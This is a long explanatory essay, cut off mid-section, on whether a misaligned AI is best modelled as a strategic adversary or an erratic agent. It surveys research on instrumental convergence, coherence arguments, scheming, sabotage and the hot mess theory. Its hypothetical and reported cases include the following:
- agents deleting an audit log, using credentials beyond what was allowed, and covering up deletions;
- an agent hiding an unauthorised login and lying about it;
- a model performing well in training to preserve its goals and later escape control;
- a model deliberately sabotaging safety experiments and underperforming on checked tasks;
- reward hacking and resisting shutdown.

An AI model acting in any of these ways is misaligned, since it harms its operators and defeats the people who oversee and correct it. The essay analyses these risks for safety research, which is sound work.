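# Modelling a Misaligned AI as a Strategic Adversary or as an Erratic Agent

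## What a threat model assumes about the AI's behaviour

A threat model is a description of who or what could cause harm, by what steps, with what abilities and against what safeguards. Security engineers have long written threat models about human intruders. Developers, researchers and governments now also write them about AI agents, because an agent can do damage nobody asked it to do.

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, combined with software that lets it take actions such as running commands, editing files, using websites and passing work to other agents. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency NIST, describes agent systems as able to plan and to take autonomous actions that affect the world outside them, sometimes "with little to no human oversight".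 *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives nearly the same definition and adds that an agent adapts as it works through several steps with uncertain outcomes.

Suppose an AI agent looks after one of a company's servers. One night the disk is almost full, and an engineer asks the agent to make room so that the billing run can finish. The server also holds an audit log, which records who changed what and when. Someone has left a note in the same folder that reads "only copy, do not remove." The agent opens the note, then deletes the log. The billing run finishes, and in the morning an auditor finds the log gone.

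Most of a threat model for this event is easy to write. The harm is a lost record, the step is one delete command, the ability is write access to the folder, and the safeguard is a note that nothing enforces. These facts don't explain why the agent deleted the record or what it will do next.

### Misalignment, capability and propensity

A model is misaligned if it acts, or is disposed to act, in ways its developers and users did not intend and would object to. Authors disagree about what the term applies to. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a paper on arguments that AI agents would seek power, collects several definitions. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales apply it to goals, which are misaligned if they are undesirable from a human perspective. Joe Carlsmith applies it to behaviour, but only when the behaviour arises from problems with the system's objectives. A deletion in the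 audit log that came from a slip would therefore not count as misalignment on Carlsmith's definition, while an agent that never deleted anything could still be misaligned on Ngo and Bales's. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has since defined misalignment as a property of a particular computation inside the model, which need not be observable (reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026).

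Most of these accounts don't count honest mistakes as misalignment. If there had been no note in the folder, the agent would have lacked the information it needed, and a better-informed agent with the same aims would have left the log alone. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a primer from a Washington think tank, uses the term more broadly. Its range runs from ordinary errors, such as a false statement that a model produces by accident, through strategic misbehaviour in pursuit of an objective, to persistent malign objectives.

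A model's capability is what it can do, and its propensity is how often it does it unprompted under given conditions. For example, an agent with command of the file system is capable of deleting a log, and its propensity to do so is the share of similar runs in which it would. The two are hard to separate in practice, since an agent that never does something may be unable to. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this difficulty by giving an agent two tools, one safe and one harmful. It tells the agent that both achieve the same objective and explicitly warns it against the harmful one. The safe tool then returns errors. Because the agent has everything it needs to use either tool, its choice reflects inclination more than skill.

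### Why the actor is an open question

NIST's notice divides the new security risks of agents into three groups. In one, an attacker feeds the agent hostile data or corrupts its training. In another, someone has planted a backdoor in the model. A person is responsible for the harm in both. In the third, nobody has compromised the model, but it threatens a system anyway, for instance by pursuing misaligned objectives or by following the literal wording of a task without achieving its purpose.

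People who model human attackers, such as burglars, can assume that the attacker intends the harm and keeps the same aims and memories from one day to the next. They can then concentrate on the attacker's skill, money and access. Engineers who model equipment failure can assume there are no aims at all, since a corroded valve has none. An AI agent fits neither picture well. It can write a plan in plain language and follow it for hours, but a fresh copy with the same instructions may do something else, and the agent's next session may start with no memory of the last.

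Published assessments assume different kinds of AI behaviour. Sehwag and colleagues assume a "competent, goal-directed" agent that bears no malice and aims mainly to complete its task, but may take a forbidden action as a shortcut when time or resources run out. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, assume an AI that gathers resources, preserves itself and resists interference because doing so helps with almost any goal. They exclude AI that is "merely unpredictable but not goal-directed", arguing that a system which actively resists correction is much harder to recover from. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covers risks from misaligned actions whether or not the model intends them, but excludes honest mistakes.

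An agent that deleted the log only to free up space would fit Sehwag and colleagues' description exactly, but Uuk and colleagues would learn little from it about the actor they were studying. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists a lack of detailed threat modelling among the gaps in the evidence on loss of control, and the choice of actor is one detail that short threat models tend to leave implicit.

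An assessor who cannot tell whether a misaligned AI is strategic or erratic might assume the most dangerous kind of actor to get a conservative bound, meaning an estimate at least as high as the true risk. This works only if the assumed actor is at least as dangerous as the real one on every route to harm that matters.

### Four properties that come apart

Descriptions of a dangerous AI often combine four properties: it intends harm, has the same goals in every situation, follows long plans, and is good at what it does. An agent can have any of these without the rest.

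An agent intends a harm if the harm is its goal or its chosen means to a goal, but not if the harm is a side effect. An AI that deletes a log to destroy evidence intends the harm, while one that deletes the same log to free up space does not. Intention in this sense doesn't require malice, and using the term doesn't imply any view about whether the AI is conscious. CSIS makes the related point that harm can become a tool for achieving a benign objective.

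An agent's goals persist across contexts if it pursues the same ends when it manages servers, drafts letters and reviews code. Persistence of plans over time instead requires the agent to act today in preparation for a step it intends to take next week, which usually requires some way of carrying information forward. *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* (2026), from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, raises the possibility that developers might deliberately give agents more ways to do this, such as persistent memory and continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after release.

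Finally, competence is the ability to succeed at what one attempts, and it comprises several abilities. Anthropic treats careful and decisive action as a distinct one, which means judging when a covert act would succeed and holding back at all other times. A model that writes excellent code could still be very bad at this.

Some brief cases show the properties separating:

- A competent agent with no lasting goal finds an ingenious way into a locked folder because tonight's task requires a file from it. In the next session it shows no interest in locked folders.
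- A persistent planner that plans badly keeps notes on how to copy itself to an outside machine. It returns to the notes every night, and every night it tries the same command and sets off the same alarm.
- An agent with stable goals and no plans inflates the marks of its own model family whenever someone asks it to grade AI systems. No memory connects one occasion with another.
- An agent that intends harm only briefly slips into the part of a saboteur during one long conversation, wrecks a file on purpose, and is harmless in every other conversation.

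Coherence, the degree to which behaviour serves the same goals, can hold across repeated runs, across contexts or over time. An agent that deletes the log every time the same night's billing is rerun, but never tampers with records anywhere else, is coherent across runs but not across contexts. Writers often don't specify which kind of coherence they mean. In its April update, Anthropic uses "coherent misalignment" to mean that a single, broadly consistent misaligned agent is behind most of the model's actions, which is mainly a claim about contexts. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, uses a statistical measure that concerns runs, called error-incoherence. This is the share of a model's error that comes from variation between runs rather than from a consistent mistake, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores zero.

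### Four accounts of one deletion

Four assumptions about the actor are in common use. Set against the four properties, they differ as follows.

| Assumption | Does the agent intend harm? | Same goals across contexts? | Do plans persist over time? | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic adversary | Yes, at least as a means | Yes | Yes | High enough to hide its aims |
| Erratic agent | Not for any lasting purpose | No | No | Any level |
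| Overeager agent | No, harm is a side effect | Only a push to finish whatever the task is | Until the task ends | Often high |
| Agent misaligned only in some contexts | Open | No | Open, though hard to sustain outside those contexts | Open |

A strategic adversary is a misaligned AI that holds stable goals, plans over long periods and hides its intentions. It schemes, which means that it covertly pursues goals the developers did not intend, including by behaving well when observed. In the audit-log case, such an agent might have given itself an unauthorised login three weeks earlier, which the log recorded. It would delete the log to hide this, using the full disk as a pretext. It would then work well and wait to use the login until a night when nobody was watching. If the engineer asked about the log, it would apologise and blame the disk. Investigators would look for an entry that the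 agent had reason to remove, for larger and less important files that it passed over, and for a false account afterwards. They could also rebuild the server without the incriminating entry and see whether the agent still deletes the log, since a strategic adversary would then have no motive to do so.

An erratic agent's harmful acts vary from run to run and serve no lasting goal. If the agent is erratic, it had several ways to free up space, and its reasoning led to the delete command but could easily have led elsewhere. If it were restarted a hundred times from the same point, it might compress the log in sixty runs, ask the engineer in thirty-five and delete the log in five. What it does after deleting the log has no particular connection with the deletion. It may report what happened candidly, try to restore the file, or break something unrelated. The evidence for this account is that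 outcomes vary across runs and that no log entry or feature of the task has been found to change the odds much.

Overeager task completion means exceeding one's authority, or ignoring an obvious limit, to finish an assigned task. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), which credits Anthropic with the label "overeagerness", gives examples of agents using credentials they should not, changing settings they were not supposed to change, or deleting files. On this account, the agent deleted the log because it was the biggest file on the disk and the billing run needed the space. The agent finishes the job, reports success, perhaps without mentioning the log, and stops. The problem recurs when another limit blocks another task. Investigators could test this explanation by giving the agent a bigger disk, because an overeager agent with enough space should leave the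 log alone. Changing the log's entries should make no difference.

Recklessness and reward hacking are related to overeagerness but distinct from it. An action is reckless if it is dangerous or destructive and disregards stated or obvious safety limits, but is not intended to cause harm. The overeager agent's deletion is reckless. An erratic agent's deletion may be reckless too, even if the agent gains nothing by it. Reward hacking is getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. For example, if an automatic check scored the agent only on free disk space, an agent that also deleted the billing data would get a perfect score, but the company would have no bills to send its customers.

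The last assumption is about where misalignment appears. Misalignment is pervasive if it appears across a broad range of inputs, so that ordinary testing should find it, and context-dependent if it appears only in some situations, which testing may miss. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases much of its argument on this distinction. Suppose the server agent is faultless except in very long sessions filled with other agents' error messages, where it deletes records nearly every time. After the billing night, it works well again until the same conditions recur. Investigators who replayed the whole session would see the deletion again. If they replayed only the engineer's last request on a clean machine, they would see no deletion and might wrongly conclude that the agent was erratic.

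Context-dependence does not specify a motive, so it can overlap with the other three assumptions. The overlap with the strategic adversary is the awkward one because, as Mowshowitz objects, the context that triggers the misbehaviour could be the agent's own confidence that it is not in training or under evaluation. An agent that deletes logs only when it has that confidence is misaligned only in some contexts, but it is also behaving exactly as a strategic adversary would.

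Every rerun is a test, and a model may recognise or suspect that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. A strategic adversary that recognised the rebuilt server could spare the log in both versions, leaving investigators with no difference to compare. The agent's conduct during the original incident is less affected by this problem. Anthropic's alignment assessment of cybersecurity incidents (2026) considers whether the agent concealed evidence, tried to coordinate with other agents or tried to stop the task. On the billing night, an attempt to abandon the job would fit badly with overeagerness, and a message asking another agent to delete the backups would be hard to explain as a random slip. Concealment is weaker evidence of a strategic adversary, since an overeager agent may also keep quiet about a deletion that would make its work look bad.

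## The case for assuming a strategic adversary

People who assume a strategic adversary argue that almost any goal gives a capable agent reasons to protect itself and hide, that training may favour agents that do so, and that such an agent would be the most dangerous kind to overlook. They rarely argue from incidents like the deleted log. The three arguments are independent, so someone who finds the first weak and the second unlikely can still accept the third.

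### Instrumental goals

An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps with something else. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro applied the idea to AI early on. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk, describes a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot would try to stop anyone from unplugging it, because it could play no more chess after a shutdown. It would also try to copy itself to other machines and take resources that would help it play. It would do this without being programmed to fear death, as long as it chose the actions most likely to achieve its goal and could foresee that a shutdown would prevent it from playing.

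In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this into a general thesis called instrumental convergence. The thesis is that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Self-preservation is one such aim. Another is keeping one's final goals unchanged, because an agent is more likely to bring about what it wants now if it still wants it later. Bostrom considers this second aim more basic than survival for software, which can make exact copies of itself, because any copy that still had the goal could finish the job. In some cases an agent might change its own goals, for example so that others could trust it to keep a bargain.

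If the server agent cares about anything months ahead, it has a reason to avoid being replaced, and so to hide whatever would lead its owners to replace it. It would then have stable goals, plan far ahead and conceal things, all without malice.

David Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that Bostrom's thesis conflates two claims. Power may help an agent achieve its goals, but it doesn't follow that the agent will seek power, because agents usually have several goals. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law, and so would not rob a bank even with a guarantee of getting away with it. Arguments that AI threatens human extinction or permanent loss of control need the even stronger claim that many agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree.

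In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to give convergence a mathematical basis. In their model, most reward functions, which are rules for scoring states of the world, favour keeping options open. Thorstad argues that this result also fails to show that catastrophe would follow. "Most" here means most of all possible reward functions, and developers don't pick theirs at random.

A threat model for a server agent does not require Thorstad's strongest claim, since an agent that hides an unauthorised login is strategic even if it has no interest in world domination. But the point about competing goals still applies, because an agent that wants to stay in service and also cares about honesty may admit to the login.

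### Coherence and the money pump

The instrumental convergence argument assumes an agent that already has a goal and pursues it consistently. Coherence arguments try to explain why capable agents would be consistent, and they usually begin with a money pump.

In Omohundro's version, an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Suppose it starts in Chicago with $900 and will pay $100 for each move to a city it prefers. It pays to go to New York, then to Memphis, then back to Chicago, where it now has $600. After two more rounds, it has no money left.

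A traveller who saw all the fares in advance might stay at home. Johan Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, therefore uses a stricter test, in which an otherwise rational agent must end up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew beforehand what choices it would face.

AI safety writers have concluded from losses like these that an agent that never wastes resources in this way must act as if it maximises expected utility. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, and expected utility is the average of those numbers weighted by probability. For example, a gamble with a 30% chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 70% chance of one worth 0 has an expected utility of 3. Omohundro thinks advanced AI would move towards this ideal because competitors exploit irrational agents, and because a self-improving AI would look for its weaknesses and remove them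 before anyone exploited them. Like the strategic adversary, an agent that maximises one utility function over outcomes has the same goals in every context.

The mathematics behind this comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that an agent's choices fit expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
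- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if the agent prefers one gamble to another, it still does after someone mixes the same third gamble into both in the same proportion.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixtures of A and C are better than B and others are worse.

The theorem itself doesn't concern losing money, so money-pump arguments have to supply that link. Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that they don't. Thornley reviewed the theorems that AI safety writers cite and found none that proves an agent must either maximise expected utility or pursue a strategy that is worse by its own standards. The three-city example rules out only circular preferences.

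Thornley mainly challenges completeness, the assumption that an agent either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and may still have none after a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. It differs from indifference, because the extra dollar would make an indifferent person prefer the egg. An agent with preferential gaps does not maximise expected utility.

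The agent can avoid being exploited through this gap if it never accepts anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Suppose it swaps the egg and a dollar for the album, and a trader then offers it the egg alone for the album. Accepting would leave it a dollar poorer than when it started. Under the rule, it refuses and keeps the album, because it has already given up the egg and the dollar. This doesn't go against any of its preferences, since it never preferred the egg to the album.

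A critic in the comments responded with a small theorem of this kind and its proof, but the theorem assumes that the agent can put a price on every possible swap, which already assumes completeness. Doody raises a more serious difficulty in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, arguing that any plausible decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences will violate transitivity if it also obeys the modest principle that an agent shouldn't disprefer an option that never does worse than the alternative. Thornley's defence assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, so it is less secure than it looks if Doody is right.

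Thornley has also turned incomplete preferences into a design for safer agents. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes an agent that has preferences only between courses of events of the same length. It might prefer earning $10 before a Friday shutdown to earning $5 before the same shutdown, but have no preference between shutting down on Friday and on Monday. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each shutdown time is. It then has no reason to give anything up to delay shutdown. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) describes a reward function for training agents in this direction. If the design works, an agent can be useful without Omohundro's drive to protect itself, though developers would have to aim for this deliberately.

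Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised the more basic objection that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that lies on the floor and twitches is acting perfectly if we give a utility of 1 to whatever it does in each situation and 0 to everything else. The agent going round the three cities may likewise just want the round trip. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, sets out Shah's argument before answering it, and gives the example of a tourist who pays to go to Paris and pays again to come home, without being exploited by the airline. So knowing only that an AI maximises expected utility gives us no information about whether it will gather resources or resist shutdown.

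Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, replies that coherence can change the probability of a behaviour without ruling anything out. Grace also distinguishes an agent's actual preferences from those an observer could invent for it. For example, an assistant might buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrade to $7 for extra morning classes, and then accept $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for evenings only, $1 more than the ordinary membership. An observer could invent a utility function consistent with these choices. But if the assistant really wants its user to have more money and a better membership, its choices have left the user worse off on both counts, and both the assistant and its developers have a reason to fix that. Grace guesses that such repairs usually make an agent better at pursuing ordinary goals, and rarely turn it into something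 like the twitching robot.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure towards coherence is. Humans have been around for hundreds of thousands of years and still have inconsistent preferences. Grace adds that an agent may fix one conflict and end up just as inconsistent as before. Grace also describes systems, such as a robot that tidies a house, that reliably push towards some result through many fixed responses without ever looking for new ways to achieve it. Nothing in such a system would make it more coherent over time.

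Shah's objection does not apply to an agent that cares only about the final state of the world. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* contains a proof for this case. For example, an agent that cares only about its final city and its bank balance has no reason to make the round trip. However, the proof does not hold when the agent is unsure of the world's current state, as any real agent would be.

An agent may pursue an outcome very effectively but only within narrow limits. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will...* gives the example of real chess engines, which are far better than any human but have never tried to hack their way out of a game, because they only consider legal moves. This is a useful counterpoint to Omohundro's robot, but it is less reassuring about an agent with a command line, whose available actions include almost anything the computer can do.

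The coherence arguments give some reason to expect more consistency from an agent that already cares about future outcomes and can notice when it is defeating its own purposes, but they don't prove that advanced AI will have stable goals. Whether AI agents have those two traits depends largely on how developers train them.

### Why training might produce a schemer

Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) defines scheming more narrowly than usual, as performing well in training in order to gain power later, either for the model itself or for other AIs. A schemer must have situational awareness, meaning that it understands its own position, including the process that is training it. It must also want something beyond the current episode, which is roughly the period over which training pushes it to do well, and it must see good performance as a route to power.

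In the best-known version, the model schemes to protect its goals from training, which Carlsmith calls goal-guarding. With a server agent, it might go like this:

1. Developers reward the agent for keeping machines running. It comes to want as many machines as possible to run forever, whatever their owners want.
2. It works out that it is in training and that low scores lead to changes in its behaviour and goals.
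3. It reasons that if it refuses to shut down a machine, it will score badly, and training will change what it wants. Its later self would then no longer keep the machines running.
4. It therefore shuts down machines on request and scores as well as an agent that really wants to help.
5. Training finds little to correct, so the goal survives until release.
6. The agent continues to behave well until it has a good chance of escaping human control.

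Carlsmith's main reason for taking scheming seriously is that so many goals could lead to it. Relatively few goals produce high scores directly, but if scheming works, a model with almost any long-term goal, such as running machines or paperclips, has the same reason to score well. Training might happen to give a model one of these goals before the model understands its situation, and then reinforce it. Training might also turn an honest model into a schemer if that were the easiest way to raise its score.

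Carlsmith doubts several steps. Training continues to adjust the model after it starts scheming. If its goals are not separate from its skills and habits, the adjustments will change the goals too, and step 5 fails. Carlsmith credits Grace with the related objection that a scheming model behaves equally well whatever its long-term goal, so training doesn't keep any particular goal in place and the model may drift from one to another. Such a model would hide its aims consistently, but its final aims would change, so it wouldn't fit either the strategic adversary or the erratic agent very well.

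The last step may not be worthwhile either. Escape might be unlikely, or so distant that the model would gain more by acting on its goal now. Scheming also takes extra reasoning, which could lower the model's scores, and developers could make this effect larger by giving the model less time. Some other versions of the story don't need goal-guarding, for instance because different AIs end up with similar values or cooperate. Carlsmith finds these possible but mostly more speculative.

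In 2023, Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25%. His estimate applies to a model somewhat better than humans that developers train with standard methods on varied, long, real-world tasks. It also assumes that the model is aware of its situation and coherently goal-directed, which people who expect erratic agents dispute. Someone who gives coherent goals a 50% chance, and thinks scheming impossible without them, would arrive at 12.5%.

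Thorstad doubts that training will produce goals so far from what developers intended. The standard examples involve simple systems, such as an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then kept collecting keys while ignoring the chests. Language models have a much better grasp of what people mean. Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that such models don't interpret instructions in an absurdly literal way, but a schemer would also know the right answer and give it, so the refusal is poor evidence against scheming.

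Commercial pressure may make long-term goals more likely. A company would rather tell an agent to keep its servers in order for a year than approve every command, and Grace points out that a goal-directed system saves its user from working out the strategy. Carlsmith expects developers to have incentives to train models to pursue aims over long periods. Grace also sees pressure against goal-directed systems. Users who can't state exactly what they want will suffer from an agent that pursues their stated goal relentlessly, and employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways.

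An AI can also be able to do long tasks without having goals that outlast them, just as a builder can spend a year on a house and want nothing more from it once the owners move in. The demand for long tasks therefore supports the overeager-agent model at least as well as the strategic-adversary model. The two models differ less as tasks get longer, because an agent that cares only about a year-long task still has a year to plan.

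### The argument from stakes

Developers normally improve their systems by finding small failures and fixing them. If a careless agent deletes a log, someone will probably notice, and the developers can change its training or its permissions. A schemer would try to avoid small failures, or would disguise them. Developers could then improve the system for years without learning anything about its scheming, the problem that matters most.

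Carlsmith illustrates the danger of a schemer by comparing it with a model that only wants a high score on its current episode. Developers can expose the score-seeker with an honest test, in which they credibly offer a high score for bad behaviour and see whether the model takes it. A schemer might turn the offer down because it expects to gain more later. The score-seeker has no interest in a takeover after its episode ends, and it would report another AI's plans if that raised its score. It would also do its best on any task that developers can check. A schemer might deliberately do badly on such tasks, or undermine safety research long before it was strong enough to escape.

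A schemer could still deserve most of the attention even if it is unlikely, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a misaligned agent has a 90% chance of being erratic and a 10% chance of being a schemer, and that either would do one unit of harm if nobody intervened. Suppose also that learning from visible failures prevents 99% of the erratic agent's harm but only 10% of the schemer's. The expected harm that remains is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 from the erratic agent and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 from the schemer, ten times as much. If the probability of a schemer were only 0.1%, its expected harm would fall to 0.0009, less than a tenth of the erratic agent's. The argument from stakes therefore still needs some estimate of how likely scheming is, which has to come from the arguments about theory and training.

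Evan Hubinger's *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems* (2024) gives the most detailed account of what such an agent might do at roughly human level. Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher writing in a personal capacity, expects most of the direct risk of a takeover to come from more intelligent systems, but he thinks the decisive mistake may happen earlier, when AIs take over most alignment research from humans. In one scenario, a fictional laboratory uses a model to run experiments that test whether that same model is misaligned. The model has acquired a misaligned goal through training on long research tasks. To pass that goal on to its successors, it mislabels evidence of its own deception and introduces errors that make safety experiments look more successful than they were. The laboratory finds some of the errors but takes them for ordinary mistakes.

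A developer who already believes that its agents are erratic can explain any sabotage it discovers as a mistake. This is the best reply that people who assume a strategic adversary have to those who don't.

The plan requires a lot of the model, however. Hubinger lists four abilities it would need: planning, situational awareness, acting without arousing suspicion, and consistency, meaning that separate copies follow the same plan in different contexts. To test for them, Hubinger proposes a war game in which one instance of the model writes a strategy and sends identical instructions to many copies. Each copy must then work out its own part without communicating with the others, unless they find a covert way to do so. The game should be hard enough that most unprepared human teams lose, but still winnable for some well-prepared ones.

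A commenter replied that a model would more likely get caught attempting sabotage than succeed on its first try, and that the failure would put everyone on guard. This is plausible if the failed attempt is obviously deliberate, but less so if it looks like another bug. Carlsmith also raises the possibility that, to avoid detection, schemers would do nothing wrong until they were almost certain to succeed. Humans could benefit from their good work in the meantime, but would have very little evidence that anything was wrong.

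Preparing for such an agent severely limits how a developer can use its own model. Hubinger suggests that once a model is capable of catastrophic sabotage, its developer should not use it for everyday work, even internally, until it has made a case that doing so is safe. One commenter called the restrictions "wildly unaffordable", but later accepted that a safety case could lift them. Hubinger would accept any of three grounds: the model isn't consistently pursuing a misaligned goal across contexts, it couldn't do serious damage even if it were, or the developer would find out and have concrete evidence. An erratic agent could satisfy the first ground and still delete the log, so a developer that relied on that ground alone would need some other protection against harm from a model with no consistent goal.

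## The case for assuming an erratic agent

Some researchers doubt that a highly capable AI would have one consistent goal. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine learning researcher then at Google Brain, argued in 2023 that most work on misaligned superintelligence assumed a very smart machine would be "supercoherent", meaning it would pursue its goals far more consistently than any person or human institution does. He questioned that assumption, pointing first to humans, who seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet yet want incompatible things, change their minds and sabotage their own plans.

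Sohl-Dickstein proposed that agents usually become less coherent as they become more intelligent, which he called the hot mess theory of intelligence. An agent is coherent in this sense if everything it does, across contexts and over time, serves one set of goals. He had noticed that when language models of the time did something unexpected, the behaviour was poorly thought out and almost never served a rival goal. A small change to the prompt or the random seed could alter it.

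If advanced AI is like this, its failures will look more like industrial accidents than like one misdirected plan. Suppose three agents look after a company's servers. One postpones the nightly backup because the network is busy. Another sees the backup in the schedule and records it as done. The third needs disk space, trusts the record and deletes last week's copy. Then a disk fails and the company loses its data, although none of the agents was working towards that. Anthropic, whose 2026 experiments test a narrower version of the theory, gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry while the reactor melts down.

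Sohl-Dickstein finds the prospect of incoherent AI somewhat reassuring, because an incoherent AI would show its faults at every stage of development, whereas a supercoherent one might cooperate until its aims diverged from ours. However, this holds only for common faults. If an agent deletes the wrong file once in 100,000 sessions, developers who watch 1,000 sessions have about a 1% chance of seeing it.

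### The survey

To test the theory, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 people he knew. All of them had a doctorate or were working towards one, and most had done research in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them listed 60 entities in total, with one person each covering machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. One of the five had also written a list and is counted twice in Anthropic's later account of the survey, which gives the number of subjects as 15.

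To avoid steering the result, Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell the subjects his hypothesis, shuffled the starting order, and had different people rank the entities on intelligence and on coherence. Within each of three groups, living creatures (including humans), organisations, and machine learning models, the entities judged more intelligent were also judged less coherent. Models were judged far less coherent than living creatures ranked as similarly intelligent.

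He called this a pilot experiment, and it has considerable weaknesses. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed strongly about coherence. Some rankings are also implausible. One commenter in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, an online discussion of the survey, reports that only two of the five intelligence raters placed GPT-3, an early large language model, above an oak tree.

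Another commenter thinks the result for organisations comes from how the list was made. People asked to name organisations will name famous ones, and an organisation can become famous by being clever or by being single-minded. Organisations that are neither clever nor single-minded rarely get on the list. Among those that do, the less clever ones will tend to be single-minded, even if the two qualities are unrelated in organisations generally.

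The most damaging objection is that simple things may only look coherent because they are easy to describe. A thermostat seems to have a single goal, keeping a room at 20 degrees. If it runs the heating all day beside an open window, we don't call this self-defeating, because it can't close windows, though a person who did the same would seem disorganised. Sohl-Dickstein anticipated part of this objection when he wrote that crows might be just as coherent as sea anemones, and seem less so because we understand fewer of their actions.

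The wording of the question adds to the problem. Sohl-Dickstein gave his raters three phrasings of it: how far an entity's behaviour optimises one fixed utility function, how far it fits a self-consistent set of goals, and how far it avoids undermining itself. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a 2026 critique by the pseudonymous writer RobertM, points out that an entity can fit one of these descriptions but not another. A woman who runs a bakery, sings in a choir and collects maps has no single goal, but her interests don't conflict, whereas someone who makes the same resolution every January and drops it every February is undermining himself. An AI with many compatible goals would rank low on coherence but could still be very good at everything it tried.

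The survey shows that a small group of researchers see cleverer things as messier, but it can't show whether they are right or whether that messiness would make an AI less able to carry out a plan.

### Why one goal is hard to maintain

Sohl-Dickstein argues that intelligence would bring disorder because complex systems are harder to control than simple ones, and Anthropic has since explained how this applies to language models. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning its state changes step by step according to a rule. Its state is roughly the text so far, and each step adds a piece of text or an action. An optimiser is a dynamical system whose steps keep bringing it closer to a goal. A language model doesn't start out as an optimiser, so developers have to train it both to act as one and to aim at what they want. It is unclear which of the two kinds of training will remain more effective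 as models grow.

To make steady progress towards one goal, an agent needs a suitable next step in every situation it might reach, and the number of situations can grow exponentially with the number of facts that describe them. A server described by ten yes-or-no facts has 1,024 possible states, and one described by twenty has over a million. An agent that manages a server, answers email and gives work to other agents faces far more situations, and its training will have covered only a tiny fraction of them.

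Small lapses also accumulate unless something corrects them. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of losing track of its task at each step, independently of the other steps. Over 100 steps, it has a 63% chance of losing track at least once. If the agent repairs nine lapses out of ten, the chance of an unrepaired one falls to about 10%. But many real-world actions, such as deleting the only copy of a log, can't be repaired.

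Anthropic adds a more abstract argument, that the optimisers of a fixed goal have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems, meaning that a system picked at random would almost certainly not be one. RobertM answers with a passage written by Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, which argues that systems that produce grammatical English or do arithmetic have measure zero too, and that training produces them anyway because it doesn't pick at random. In a reply, one of the paper's authors agreed and said the point was that developers have to work hard for almost every interesting property, including coherence.

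Developers are already working hard to keep models on task for longer. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, trained its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to continue a task after filling its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to handle engineering tasks that span twenty-four hours*, the model condenses the session's history, keeps the task and the key steps, and carries on. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which concerns a later model built for long-running work, OpenAI reports that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and that training them to remember kept the model aligned for longer. The hot mess theory would predict the first finding, and the second suggests that developers can reduce the problem.

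The paper answers this too, arguing that developers try to reduce the total number of errors and don't much care whether the remaining ones are consistent or scattered, so a better agent may still be erratic, only less often. This seems right about training for accuracy in general. It is less convincing about training for long tasks, because losing track of the task is one of the main faults that such training tries to remove. But an agent that follows its instructions for a week has become more coherent within that task, and may still have no goal that it carries into the next.

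Competition could also push AI towards coherence. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* argues that incoherent AIs would struggle to take over the world but would also be hard to sell, so developers will end up selecting for coherence along with intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein's own explanation of why living creatures are more coherent supports this. He suggests that evolution keeps an increase in intelligence only if the animal uses it to survive and reproduce. Customers who drop unreliable agents might have a similar effect on AI.

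### How much coherence a dangerous AI needs

Sohl-Dickstein acknowledges that an AI could become less coherent and more effective at the same time. He suggests a rough formula:

effective capability = total capability × the fraction applied coherently

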